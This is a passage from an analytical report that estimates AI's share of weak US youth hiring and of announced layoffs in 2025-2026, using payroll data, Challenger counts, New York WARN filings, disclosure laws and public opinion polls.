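Neither figure is a firm limit. The strictest estimates are too imprecise to rule out zero, and AI's share could exceed three quarters if education is mostly a channel through which AI works. The range also assumes that each missing job has one cause, which may be wrong. For example, a firm might have stopped hiring junior programmers in 2022 because interest rates were high, then not resumed in 2025 because AI had made the hires unnecessary.

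These shares imply only a small effect on total employment. The two most exposed fifths held about 57% of young workers' jobs in 2022, so a 21-point difference in growth there equals 12% of all jobs held by people aged 22 to 25. That age group holds less than a tenth of all jobs in the sample, so the shortfall is at most about 1.2% of the total. If AI caused between a quarter and three quarters of it, AI reduced total employment by 0.3% to 0.9%. If the national gap is only a sixth as large as ADP's, as the Census survey suggests, the lower figure falls to 0.05%. With roughly 160 million jobs on American payrolls, the range is 80,000 to 1.4 million jobs. The top figure is probably too high, because a graduate who takes a café job instead of an office job widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in the more exposed group and raising it in the less exposed one.

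AI's share of the slowdown in hiring is harder to estimate. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite LinkedIn data showing that, by July 2025, entry-level hiring was 23% below its pre-pandemic level and overall hiring was 18% below. If a quarter of hires were entry-level, other hiring must have fallen by about 16%. If entry-level hiring had also fallen by 16%, total hiring would have been down 16% instead of 18%, so the extra drop in entry-level hiring accounts for about a tenth of the slowdown. If half of hires were entry-level, it accounts for a little over a quarter.

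AI's share could be as large as a quarter only if AI caused all of the extra damage to beginners and did not reduce the hiring of experienced workers. Beginners suffer more in most slowdowns, so its share was probably smaller. The evidence up to mid-2025 is consistent with a share between almost nothing and a quarter, more likely in the lower half of that range. The gap between beginners and experienced workers in the payroll data has widened since then, so AI's share has probably risen.

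William Rodgers and Alice Kassens of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed about a third of the rise in unemployment among people aged 18 to 24 to growing demand for AI skills, according to Higher Ed Dive. They measured the skills employers asked for in job advertisements, not whether firms were replacing workers with AI, according to CIO Dive. Some unemployed young people may have lost out to applicants who knew how to use AI.

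### Hires that never happened

Employers leave almost no record of the jobs they decide not to fill, so researchers can estimate how many are missing only by comparing hiring in work exposed to AI with hiring in other work. If AI also reduces hiring in the comparison group, even slightly, researchers will underestimate its effect.

New companies are a larger gap in the data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that start-ups built around AI employ fewer and more senior people. When such a company takes customers from an older firm, the older firm notices only a fall in orders, like the translation agency that never bought any AI. The main payroll sample leaves out the new company because it includes only firms already operating in 2021. Payroll records also omit freelancers such as translators and illustrators, who can lose work to AI without losing a job.

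The ADP records don't identify firms, so the economists could not check which ones had adopted AI and used state-level figures instead. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states that used AI most, and fell least in states just starting to use it. But states that adopt AI quickly also tend to have more technology companies, which over-hired and then cut back, and this could also explain the difference. Linking each firm's AI use to its hiring would be a better test, though it would still miss firms that stopped hiring because they expected to buy AI later.

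## What employers told investors and what they told the state

Employers usually know better than outside researchers why they cut jobs. Companies give reasons for layoffs in press releases, staff memos and calls with investors. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm employers pay to help dismissed staff find work, counts the announced cuts every month. Larger employers planning a mass layoff in New York must also file a WARN notice, the advance warning required by US federal law and some state laws. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers on this form whether automation contributed to the layoffs.

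According to Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026), employers named AI for 142,393 announced job cuts between January and November 2026, 21% of the total. But no published count of New York's layoff notices has found any that cited automation.

### How Challenger counts AI-attributed cuts

Challenger sorts announced cuts by the reason the employer gave. Its categories include economic conditions, closings, restructuring, tariffs and, since 2023, AI. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the count is not an independent measure of what caused each cut. CME Group (2026) says the count draws on mass-layoff data from state labour departments, and advises caution because it doesn't separate cuts planned for the near future from later ones.

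Layoff announcements often mix reasons. A company may reorganise in a poor year and spend the savings on AI, and whoever classifies the announcement has to choose a category. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) reports that AI or automation was cited as a contributing cause in 56% of the 267 layoffs that another tracker, SkillSyncer, had recorded by July 2026. Challenger's figure through July was 24%, but it is a share of jobs rather than layoffs, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, a gap that wide suggests that the results depend heavily on whether AI has to be the main reason or only one of several.

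| Period | All announced cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 153,074 | 31,039 | 20% |
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| January–July 2026 | 477,033 | 112,713 | 24% |
| August–November 2026 | 215,477 | 29,680 | 14% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

Challenger counted 31,039 job cuts under AI in October 2025 (Fortune, 2025), more than half of its AI total for the year. Amazon announced 14,000 cuts that month, and its chief executive soon denied that AI was the reason. Challenger's totals don't show whether it counted Amazon's cuts under AI. If it did, they made up almost half of the October figure.

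By July 2026, employers had cited AI more than any other reason for job cuts for five months in a row. AI's share then fell, and Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, described the next three months as quiet. He thought November was different because consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI, as well as technology companies.

### How much of the rise comes from a smaller total

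AI's share of announced job cuts was 4.4 times as large in the first eleven months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025, partly because employers announced fewer cuts overall. They attributed 2.6 times as many cuts to AI, while total cuts fell 41%. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been 12% instead of 21%.

The 2025 total was unusually high because of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's campaign to shrink the federal government. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Job Cut Report November 2025* (2025) lists 293,753 cuts under "DOGE Impact", equal to about 60% of the fall in the total from 2025 to 2026. Leaving them out raises AI's share of the 2025 cuts to 6.2%, and the smaller total in 2026 then explains only about a fifth of the rise in AI's share. So employers did name AI far more often in 2026.

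AI-attributed job cuts are small compared with the ordinary turnover of the labour market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*, cited an estimate by the consultancy Oxford Economics that 1.5 to 1.8 million Americans lose their jobs each month. AI-attributed cuts averaged about 12,900 a month in 2026, less than 1% of that total. In May, the peak month, the share was 2.1% to 2.6%.

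But all the announced cuts came to about 63,000 a month, roughly 4% of job losses. The other 96% happened mostly without an announcement that Challenger counted, presumably in large part at small firms, and nobody recorded what reasons those employers would have given. The comparison therefore shows that employers have publicly tied few layoffs to AI, but it doesn't rule out that AI caused many.

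### One company's plan for 2030

Challenger counts a plan when the company announces it, even if the cuts will take years. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) gives November's total as 75,321 cuts, up 71% from October. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 of those cuts, the industry's highest monthly figure since at least 2012, up from 2,304 a year earlier. That month Procter & Gamble, the Ohio-based household goods company, said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Ohio's cuts rose from 1,380 to 15,790.

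Blumenfeld doesn't give Procter & Gamble's own number, but cuts rose by about 14,500 in both the company's industry and its state. Without the industry's increase, the November total would have been about 60,800. That is 38% above October instead of 71%, and 15% below November 2025 instead of 6% above it. Spread over the four years to the end of 2030, 14,500 cuts would average about 300 a month.

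Some of the jobs may be cut through retirement, and some may never be cut at all. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton business school, told Fortune about research on "phantom layoffs", which companies announced because such news raised their share prices, but never carried out. He said investors eventually noticed and prices stopped rising in response. A plan that runs to 2030 also depends on a forecast of what machines will be able to do by then, so it is better evidence of a company's expectations than of jobs already lost to AI.

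### The box that nobody ticked

In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a change to the form that New York employers must file at least 90 days before a mass layoff or plant closing. Employers now have to say whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff and, if it did, name the technology.

According to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*, the state received more than 750 notices from 162 employers in a little under a year, covering nearly 28,300 workers. None of the employers cited AI. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reported the same result in May. Employers' stated reasons included economic circumstances, the end of a contract, bankruptcy, the sale of the business and relocation.

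It is unclear whether the count stayed at zero during the months when companies were naming AI most often. National Law Review mentions "more than 160" companies, so its figures may date from February. Giella repeated in December that no notice had cited AI, but wrote of "the year since New York made the change", which also points to the earlier count. Employers announced most of 2026's AI-attributed cuts after February, so one of them may have ticked the box since then without appearing in any published count.

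Chance could also explain some of the gap. Employers attributed about 5% of the job cuts they announced in 2025 to AI. If the same share of employers had a reason to tick the box, about eight of the 162 should have done so, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 4,000. But a few large technology companies probably accounted for most of the AI-attributed jobs, so the share of employers could be lower. If it was 1%, the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 5.

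The result is harder to accept because the question is so broad. It covers any kind of automation, including warehouse robots and self-service tills as well as AI, and requires only that the technology contributed to the job losses. If the notices are accurate, no automation of any kind contributed to the loss of 28,300 jobs.

### Why the two audiences hear different reasons

In January 2026, Oxford Economics suspected that some firms were trying "to dress up layoffs as a good news story", a practice known as AI washing. It argued that blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to weak sales or overhiring. Its main evidence was indirect. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should be growing faster, and generally it wasn't. That is evidence against mass replacement, but AI-attributed cuts were less than 1% of job losses, and replacing that many people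 would hardly affect national productivity figures.

*Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (Bose, 2026) reports secondhand that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, acknowledged that technology executives often use AI as cover for layoffs they would have made anyway. The reported remark includes no numbers, and Altman has an interest in people not blaming AI for layoffs because his company sells it.

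If executives blame AI to please investors, the tactic doesn't work reliably. A Financial Times analysis published in the Irish Times (2026) found that fewer than half of the past year's job cut announcements lifted the company's share price the next day, about what one would expect if the announcements had no effect. Shares in companies that cited AI did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq index over the following 30 trading days, although some, such as those of the payments company Block and the network equipment maker Cisco, saw large rises.

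The 10% gap does not show that investors punished companies for naming AI. Many of the companies were software firms whose shares had already fallen because investors expected AI to hurt their business, and those shares might have kept falling even without layoffs. Carl-Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist who studies automation, believes many firms nonetheless announced cuts to "impress" investors. Executives can misjudge what investors want, or remember Block's success and overlook the other companies' results.

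Companies have reasons to avoid discussing AI's role in layoffs with anyone but investors. In January 2024 the chief executive of UPS, the delivery company, told investors that new technology, including machine learning, had helped make the largest layoffs in the company's history possible, for example by letting salespeople prepare proposals without asking pricing experts. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers and that executives had made no explicit connection between AI and the cuts. Fortune (2024) called this an "AI two-step", in which companies show investors that AI saves labour but avoid linking it directly to job losses.

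Unions could use a ticked box as evidence when they bargain over new technology or lobby for limits on it. Employers may also expect the state to impose costs later on firms that tick it. One New York bill, the automation displacement protection act, would require firms with at least 50 full-time workers to warn staff, their union and local officials before AI or other automation eliminates jobs. Affected workers would then get 90 days of continued work, equivalent pay or retraining. Deliberate violations could cost up to $10,000 a day. The bill has not become law, but if it did, a firm that had denied any automation for years would be in a better position.

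Bloomberg Law's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) predicted, before the form changed, that employers' reluctance could defeat its purpose.

Some employers may have left the box empty in good faith. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clearer guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." New York added the question to the form without amending the law behind it, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. The form also does not define automation, and employers may wonder whether AI has to be the only reason for the layoff.

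An employer can also give both answers without lying. Cappelli says that, beyond the headlines, companies that blame AI for layoffs usually say they *expect* it to cover the work. A firm that cuts jobs on that expectation can tell investors that AI is the reason and still leave the box empty, reasoning that automation has contributed nothing so far.

Surveys are a useful check because firms have less to gain from slanting their answers. In August 2025 the New York Fed surveyed businesses in New York and northern New Jersey and found that AI use had risen considerably over the previous year, but very few firms reported layoffs because of it. More had retrained staff, and some had cut back hiring. The survey covers roughly the same area and period as the first notices, so it supports the view that layoffs caused by AI were rare there in 2025, though perhaps not absent. The firms also expected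 AI to cause more layoffs later.

### Amazon and Goldman Sachs in both records

In 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that the company expected generative AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce" over the next few years, according to the NYC Comptroller's *This Report Was Not AI-Generated*. After the 14,000 layoffs that autumn, Fortune reported that Jassy said they were about culture, not costs or AI. In January 2026 the company announced about 16,000 more, giving the reason as "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy", and said it would keep investing heavily in AI.

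Some of those jobs were in New York. Fox Business' *Hundreds of NYC roles reportedly included in Amazon's job reduction plan* cites a state filing for roughly 135 corporate employees at one Manhattan office, and a source who expected more filings for over 100 others. Amazon's notices up to February must be among those that did not cite automation, so it gave the state and the public consistent answers about these layoffs. Jassy's forecast that AI would shrink Amazon's office staff complicates both answers. Amazon may have been acting on that forecast when it removed 30,000 jobs within a few months, even if nobody has yet automated them.

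Goldman Sachs notified the state that it would eliminate 310 jobs at its New York headquarters from 22 June 2025. ThinkAdvisor (2025) linked this to a plan to cut 3% to 5% of the bank's 46,500 staff that spring, in line with its annual cuts. Goldman made such cuts before it had generative AI, so the empty automation box on its state form is believable. In October, according to Fortune's *Layoffs*, the bank told staff that it would cut more jobs as AI reduced costs.

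Any notice that Goldman filed after that message would be a better test than the earlier one. If it filed any by February, none cited automation. It may instead have made the cuts elsewhere, or in groups too small to require a notice. Annual cuts can also hide an effect of AI. A bank that trims its staff every spring usually hires replacements. If software now does some of the work, the bank can make its usual cuts and hire fewer replacements. Its notices would look the same as before, and Challenger would have no new announcement to count.

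### Cases where AI did replace work

The clearest examples of AI replacing workers are in customer support. Salesforce, a business software company, cut 4,000 support positions in September 2025. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, sees the cuts as part of a wider pattern in which boards order managers to automate large parts of customer service because it employs many people and companies regard it as a cost. Even David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes New York's main disclosure bill, says the cause is clear when chatbots replace support agents.

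Oracle, another software company, said in its annual report to the federal securities regulator that its workforce fell from 162,000 to 141,000 in a year. It said separately in the report that adopting AI had "resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". Companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors in such a filing, so the statement deserves more weight than a press release. Oracle did not say in the statement how many of the 21,000 jobs AI replaced. A former strategist at Oracle told the Financial Times that the company had pressed staff to use AI and that she felt they were training their own replacement. The newspaper also linked the cuts to Oracle's rising investment in AI, so the company may have cut some of the jobs to pay for AI.

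Block is harder to classify. Its co-founder Jack Dorsey cut the company from about 10,000 people to fewer than 6,000 in 2026 and wrote to shareholders that a much smaller team using the company's AI tools could do more. Cutting two fifths of the staff at once shows that he believed this, or at least was willing to risk the company on it. Whether he was right depends on whether Block can keep its products and customers without hiring people back, which nobody could know on the day of the announcement. He was also writing to investors, the audience Oxford Economics warned about, and the share price jumped.

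These cases make it unlikely that AI washing explains all of Challenger's figure, but they don't show how much it explains, because the companies' statements rarely separate jobs lost to AI from jobs cut for other reasons. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, doubts that the big announcements are credible but thinks AI has helped companies hire less, since staff can do a little more. If she is right, the announcements exaggerate AI's effect on layoffs, and neither record captures its larger effect on hiring.

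### Laws that would make employers say more

Several governments have responded by requiring employers to disclose more. These rules differ in which job losses they cover and how closely AI must be connected to a loss.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What employers disclose | Covers jobs left unfilled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's WARN form | In use since March 2025 | Whether automation contributed to a mass layoff, and which technology | No |
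| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | In force since October 2026 | Whether cuts in a WARN notice are connected to AI or other technological change | No |
| California's SB 951 | Signed, in force from July 2027 | That AI or other automation caused a mass layoff, relocation or termination | No |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Passed, apparently awaiting the governor's decision | Yearly estimates of jobs and hours lost and gained through AI | Yes |
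| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Introduced in both chambers of Congress | AI-related layoffs, for a public report | Probably |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951 on 30 September 2026, one of several laws on AI at work that ABC News (2026) reported that day. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) explains that the law adds a disclosure to the state's layoff law and leaves the size thresholds, 60 days' notice and penalties unchanged. The state's employment department will publish a summary of the disclosures every quarter and study how AI affects hiring. California changed the law itself, so its employers have less excuse than New York's for treating the question as optional.

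If disclosure depends on whether AI "caused" a layoff, employers have a lot of discretion over what to report. In the first version of the furniture example, software accounted for 15 of the 100 jobs cut. The firm's lawyers could reasonably conclude that the slump caused the layoff and disclose nothing about those 15 jobs. In the second version, the slump and the software would each have ended the same 75 jobs alone, so the lawyers could argue that the layoff would have happened without the software.

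Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed its act in June. The layoff requirement is part of a broader law that also makes companies that use AI in hiring decisions tell applicants so. A "connection" with AI is a looser test than a cause, so the same furniture maker would find it harder to stay silent. By early December, the rule had been in force for only about two months.

New York's AI Labor Information Act would go furthest. The bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), would cover businesses with more than 50 employees and every publicly traded company that does business in the state. By 1 March each year, they would have to estimate how many employees lost their jobs or had their hours cut "due in full or in part" to AI. They would also estimate how many people they hired or gave more hours because of AI, and how many vacant positions they decided not to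 refill. The state would then publish totals by industry, region and business size.

Under this rule, the furniture maker should report 15 jobs in the first version and 75 in the second. "In part" therefore captures losses that the but-for test misses, but a ban on AI would save none of the 75 jobs in the second version. A legislature that wants to know both what contributed to job losses and what a ban would achieve needs two figures, and the Act provides for only one.

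The Act would also be the first of these measures to record positions that employers never refilled, which is where most of AI's effect on young workers seems to have occurred. A start-up that needs fewer people from the beginning would still have nothing to report, because it has no positions that were filled before.

The estimates are of doubtful quality. The Act defines which businesses it covers but not "artificial intelligence" or "displaced", and leaves the details to the state labour department's forms. Kertai argues that most AI tools make workers more productive instead of replacing them, so employers cannot say when AI contributed to a job cut. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, warns that adding up inconsistent estimates could lead lawmakers to "draw faulty conclusions". He would prefer the state to get data on AI use from the companies that build it, though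 they too have a stake in the results.

A business that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $500 a day, or about $180,000 over a full year, which the state can waive if the business complies within 90 days. The text sets no separate penalty for a poor estimate. A company could therefore report zero every year, as 162 employers in effect have already done on the WARN form. But having to write down a number and describe how it uses AI might make an implausible zero harder for a company to defend.

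Both houses passed the bill in June, in the end-of-session rush, according to Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). An earlier version taxed companies that displaced workers with AI. Its sponsor, Senator Michelle Hinchey, said she dropped the tax because she had no clear answer about where the money would go. She and union leaders then pressed Hochul to sign the remaining bill. In New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), a local union leader called it a "break wall against the AI tsunami", though the bill only requires reporting.

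Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto the AI Labor Information Act, and by 3 December she had apparently done neither. In late November she finished acting on 61 other bills and vetoed 21 of them, *Full list* (Clark, 2026) reports. One of the vetoed bills would have made AI systems warn users that their answers may be inaccurate. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that she supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails" but thought the bill too broad and possibly unconstitutional. That veto is weak evidence of how she will decide on the Act, which concerns reports to the state rather than what a product tells its users. If she signs it, the first reports will be due on 1 March 2027 and will cover 2026, a year for which many companies have probably kept no such records.

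A separate New York bill would have fixed the older form's main legal weakness by writing the question about AI into the state's WARN law. The bill has been in committee since January, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a version in the House in June 2026. Under the bill, companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, said the data would also cover changes in hiring and retraining. A national rule would let researchers compare states and give companies one definition to follow instead of a different one in each state. The bill has not passed either chamber.

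All of these measures rely on an employer's account of its own use of AI. The translation agency that lost customers to a free program could fill out all of these forms honestly and report no job losses from AI.

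## Whom the public and politicians blamed in 2025 and 2026

Most employers never give a public reason for a layoff, so the people they dismiss often have to guess. Three organisations have asked Americans who lost a job whether AI had anything to do with it. The shares who said it did were 1%, 13% and 53%.

### Why the surveys of laid-off workers disagree

The 1% comes from the Gallup survey that James and Pendell describe, in which people gave the main reason for their layoff in their own words. In Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI*, 139 people chose from four answers when asked whether AI or automation had played a role in their job loss. About 9% said AI had reduced the need for their role, 4% said it had replaced their role, 14% were unsure, and 73% said it had nothing to do with the loss. The 53% comes from Resume Genius, an online résumé service, and is reported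 in People Matters' *53% of laid-off employees believe AI contributed to job losses*.

| | Gallup | Verasight | Resume Genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Early 2026 | July–August 2025 | 2026 |
| Who answered | People still out of work because of a layoff | 139 people who lost a job in the past year | 1,000 people laid off in the past two years |
| Question | The main reason, in their own words | Did AI or automation play a role? | Did AI or automation contribute? |
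| Pointed to AI | 1% | 13% | 53% |

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the surveys' questions. A manager might tell a support agent that he is reorganising her team, a few months after the company began testing a chatbot. She could honestly answer each survey differently. She would probably write "restructuring" in Gallup's, might choose "not sure" in Verasight's, and might say in Resume Genius's that AI contributed.

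Gallup also asked for a single reason, and employers often give several. The five most common explanations that Resume Genius's respondents heard from their employers add up to 135%, with cost-cutting at 37% and restructuring at 31%. A worker whose employer gave AI as a third reason might well not mention it to Gallup.

Differences in who answered the surveys explain less of the gap. Gallup counted only people who had not found work, which should have raised its figure if people replaced by AI take longer to find a job. Employers began citing AI much more often in the spring of 2026, after Gallup's survey, which may explain some of the gap with Resume Genius. But that increase does not explain why Gallup's figure is also lower than Verasight's, which is older. Verasight's 13% represents about 18 people, so the true share could easily be half or nearly twice that.

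Of the three, only Resume Genius reported what employers had told people. About 22% of its respondents said their employer had confirmed that automation replaced their role, and 31% suspected AI without confirmation. When asked separately what reasons their employer gave, only 15% said that AI had replaced or eliminated their role. Even 15% is high, since employers blamed AI for about a tenth of the cuts they announced between January 2025 and July 2026. Some respondents may have taken a vague remark about efficiency as confirmation, or the sample may include too many people from industries where AI is a common explanation. Around three quarters of those laid off from technology, finance and business services believed AI had contributed, compared with 42% in retail and hospitality.

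Among Generation Z, the youngest group, 66% thought automation had contributed, compared with 46% of Generation X, who are in their mid-forties to early sixties. People who suspected automation without confirmation account for 14 points of that 20-point gap. The payroll data give young workers some reason for suspicion, although the data show fewer hires rather than more dismissals.

Only Gallup's question measures misattribution in the strict sense of naming the wrong main cause. In early 2026, 1% of laid-off workers named AI, so at most 1% wrongly blamed it. The opposite error may have been more common, since some of the many who cited restructuring may not have known that AI had led to it.

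The Resume Genius survey has no such limit. If employers told the truth and AI played no part in the other layoffs, the 31% who only suspected AI's role were all wrong. If employers were hiding that role, many of that 31% were right. Some of the 22% may be mistaken too, since their employers could have been AI washing.

Gallup also found a link between layoffs and AI use that workers' own explanations would miss. Among those laid off, 62% used AI once a year or less, compared with 50% of people in work, and the difference remained after controls for age, education and industry. Technology workers who used AI less than once a month were three times as likely to have been laid off as those who used it more. James and Pendell acknowledge that differences in skills or type of role could explain this. But if managers preferred to keep staff who used AI, AI use affected who lost a job, even where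 falling sales determined how many jobs were cut.

### People expect AI to take other people's jobs

Many more people fear that AI will take jobs than say it has taken theirs. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults, found that 30% of workers were concerned that AI could make their own job obsolete, up from 21% in April 2025.

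People are more pessimistic about the country as a whole. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier, and only 7% expected an increase. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a CivicScience survey of more than 7,300 adults in October 2026. Those who thought AI would speed up economic growth outnumbered those who disagreed by 10 points, but those who thought it would not create more jobs outnumbered those who thought it would by about 30 points.

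Party makes a large difference to what people expect for the country and almost none to what they expect for themselves.

| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce the number of job opportunities | 61% | 73% | 78% |
| Concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete (workers only) | 26% | 34% | 24% |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 59% | 80% | 88% |

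Democrats expected fewer jobs but were not more worried about their own jobs. This suggests that much of the gap comes from general views about technology, business and the current government, rather than from Democrats doing more of the work that AI can do. The second row covers only about 800 workers, so small differences in it mean little.

Polls about households produce higher figures. Konduparty reports a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 53% of Americans worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. This is compatible with Gallup's 27%, because if each partner in a working couple had a 27% chance of worrying, independently of the other, at least one would worry in 47% of couples.

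Mentioning AI may itself make people more worried. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (Blue Rose Research, 2026) reports that 52% of respondents were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year, while 56% were concerned that this would happen "because of artificial intelligence". The second figure should logically be no higher than the first, because anyone who loses a job to AI has lost a job. The sample was large, so the gap is probably not due to chance. People seem to find a specific story, such as losing a job to AI, more frightening than a general possibility, and nearly every poll on this subject includes that story.

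Worry about the job market also grew before large numbers of employers were citing AI. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) reports a Pew survey from autumn 2026 in which 48% of adults were very concerned that people who want work can't find it, up from 27% in July 2022 and 40% in September 2024. Thirteen points of that 21-point rise came before Trump's second term and the 2025 tariffs, so weak hiring seems the most likely reason for that part of the rise. Half of adults in the 2026 survey were also very concerned about AI's role in the economy.

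Protests are an even less reliable guide to what people blame. In *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*, Garekar (2026) connects anger over AI-linked layoffs with signs against data centres in the suburbs of Philadelphia. Quinnipiac found that 65% of Americans opposed a data centre in their own community. Given a list of three reasons, 72% of opponents chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The list did not include jobs, so the poll does not show how many opponents had layoffs in mind. Among supporters, 77% cited the jobs a data centre would create.

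### Polls that compare several culprits

Pollsters do not seem to have asked people to pick the most important cause of weak hiring from a list of the main possibilities, such as interest rates, tariffs, AI and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Such a poll could measure how many people blame the wrong cause.

The Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025) comes closest to measuring whom the public blamed. It surveyed 2,040 people aged 18 to 29 in November 2025 and found that 59% saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, compared with 48% for the outsourcing of jobs to other countries and 31% for immigration. Among respondents, 66% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans considered AI a threat.

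Those figures contrast sharply with 2016, when almost nobody in a national survey named automation or technology as the country's most important problem. Part of the difference comes from the question format, because respondents in 2016 had to think of an answer themselves. The Harvard poll also covers only young adults, the group for which the evidence that AI has reduced hiring is strongest. Still, young Americans readily see AI as a bigger threat than foreign workers.

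The Harvard figures don't show that young people blame AI for jobs already lost, because the question was about their prospects. Respondents could call all three things a threat, so the poll doesn't show which one each person thought was worst. Interest rates and tariffs were not among the three that the institute reported. A young person who blamed AI for a hiring freeze caused by high interest rates would look the same in this poll as one who judged the threat correctly.

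Question wording also mattered, particularly for Republicans. When asked whether AI would create more opportunities for them or take more away, only 37% of young Republicans said it would take more away, compared with 52% of young Democrats. Some young Republicans presumably see AI as both a threat and an opportunity.

Other pollsters have asked whom people blame for the economy without mentioning AI. In 2025, Navigator Research, a Democratic-leaning polling project, found that 52% of Americans held Trump responsible for the state of the economy and 24% held Biden responsible. By January 2026, Brookings' *The economy weakened support for President Trump in 2025* (2026) concluded that voters blamed Trump rather than Biden for worsening conditions. An AP-NORC poll reported in PBS News' *Most Americans blame Trump for high prices* (2026) found that 65% of adults blamed Trump's policies for persistently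 high costs more than factors outside his control.

Questions about prices don't show whom people blame for layoffs, and none of these questions let people blame AI. But the answers suggest that fear of AI has not stopped voters from holding the president responsible for the economy. Many Americans probably blame Trump for high prices and AI for the shortage of jobs, and some may blame both for everything. Cyrus Beschloss, whose firm ran the youth poll for Axios, similarly interpreted the answers of young people who said that AI had cost them or someone they knew a job. He said they were unhappy about almost everything, and "it's easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause."

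### Beliefs about who will gain from AI

People's beliefs about how AI affects the economy may influence which policies they support. Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would win and lose from AI. They used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. For example, it might group together people who expect AI both to raise prices and to replace skilled workers.

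A significant part of the public saw AI as a threat to consumers and a replacement for workers' skills. They were more likely to favour policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. These beliefs also followed existing party lines.

The finding matters because a law that slows AI adoption will save few jobs if something else is holding down hiring. However, the survey covers beliefs about what AI will do, and it cannot show that these beliefs led to the policy views. Someone who already wants the government to restrain big companies may readily believe that AI will harm workers. The experiments with invented politicians and layoffs give better evidence on the direction of the effect, and most of the effects they found were modest.

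*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. Workers who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry were also more likely to see the political system as "rigged". The link was strongest among those who valued their work more for its purpose, company or status than for the pay. This is again a correlation, and people who already distrust politicians may also expect the worst from new technology.

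### What American politicians and officials have said

Politicians in both parties can blame job losses on more than one cause. In July 2026 the Democratic National Committee, which runs the party nationally, wrote in *Americans Are Historically Pessimistic About Trump's Job Market* (2026) that the president's economic agenda "has hollowed out the job market". The evidence on tariffs partly supports this claim, although hiring had been slowing since 2022, when a Democrat was president.

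Trump has often blamed the economy he inherited from Biden. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) described him and his aides as putting a positive spin on the figures and deflecting blame, and noted that Biden had tried the same without much success. Blaming Biden has some basis in fact, because the slowdown began during his term. But according to Fortune, average monthly job growth fell from 168,000 in 2024 to 27,000 between May and August 2025. Fortune also attributed some business uncertainty to the tariffs.

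Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, has given the most prominent warning about AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026) note in *Meeting the Coming Wave* that in October 2025 he released a report saying AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs over the next decade. That is about three fifths of the jobs on American payrolls. This forecast does not explain why hiring is weak now, though a reader could easily think it does. A few months after the report, Sanders proposed a moratorium on new data centres.

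When Republican senator Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced their bill on reporting AI layoffs in November 2025, Hawley said that AI was already replacing American workers and cited expert projections that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within five years. AI has replaced some workers, including many in customer support, but it doesn't follow that AI caused most of the weakness in hiring. The bill would at least collect evidence on the question.

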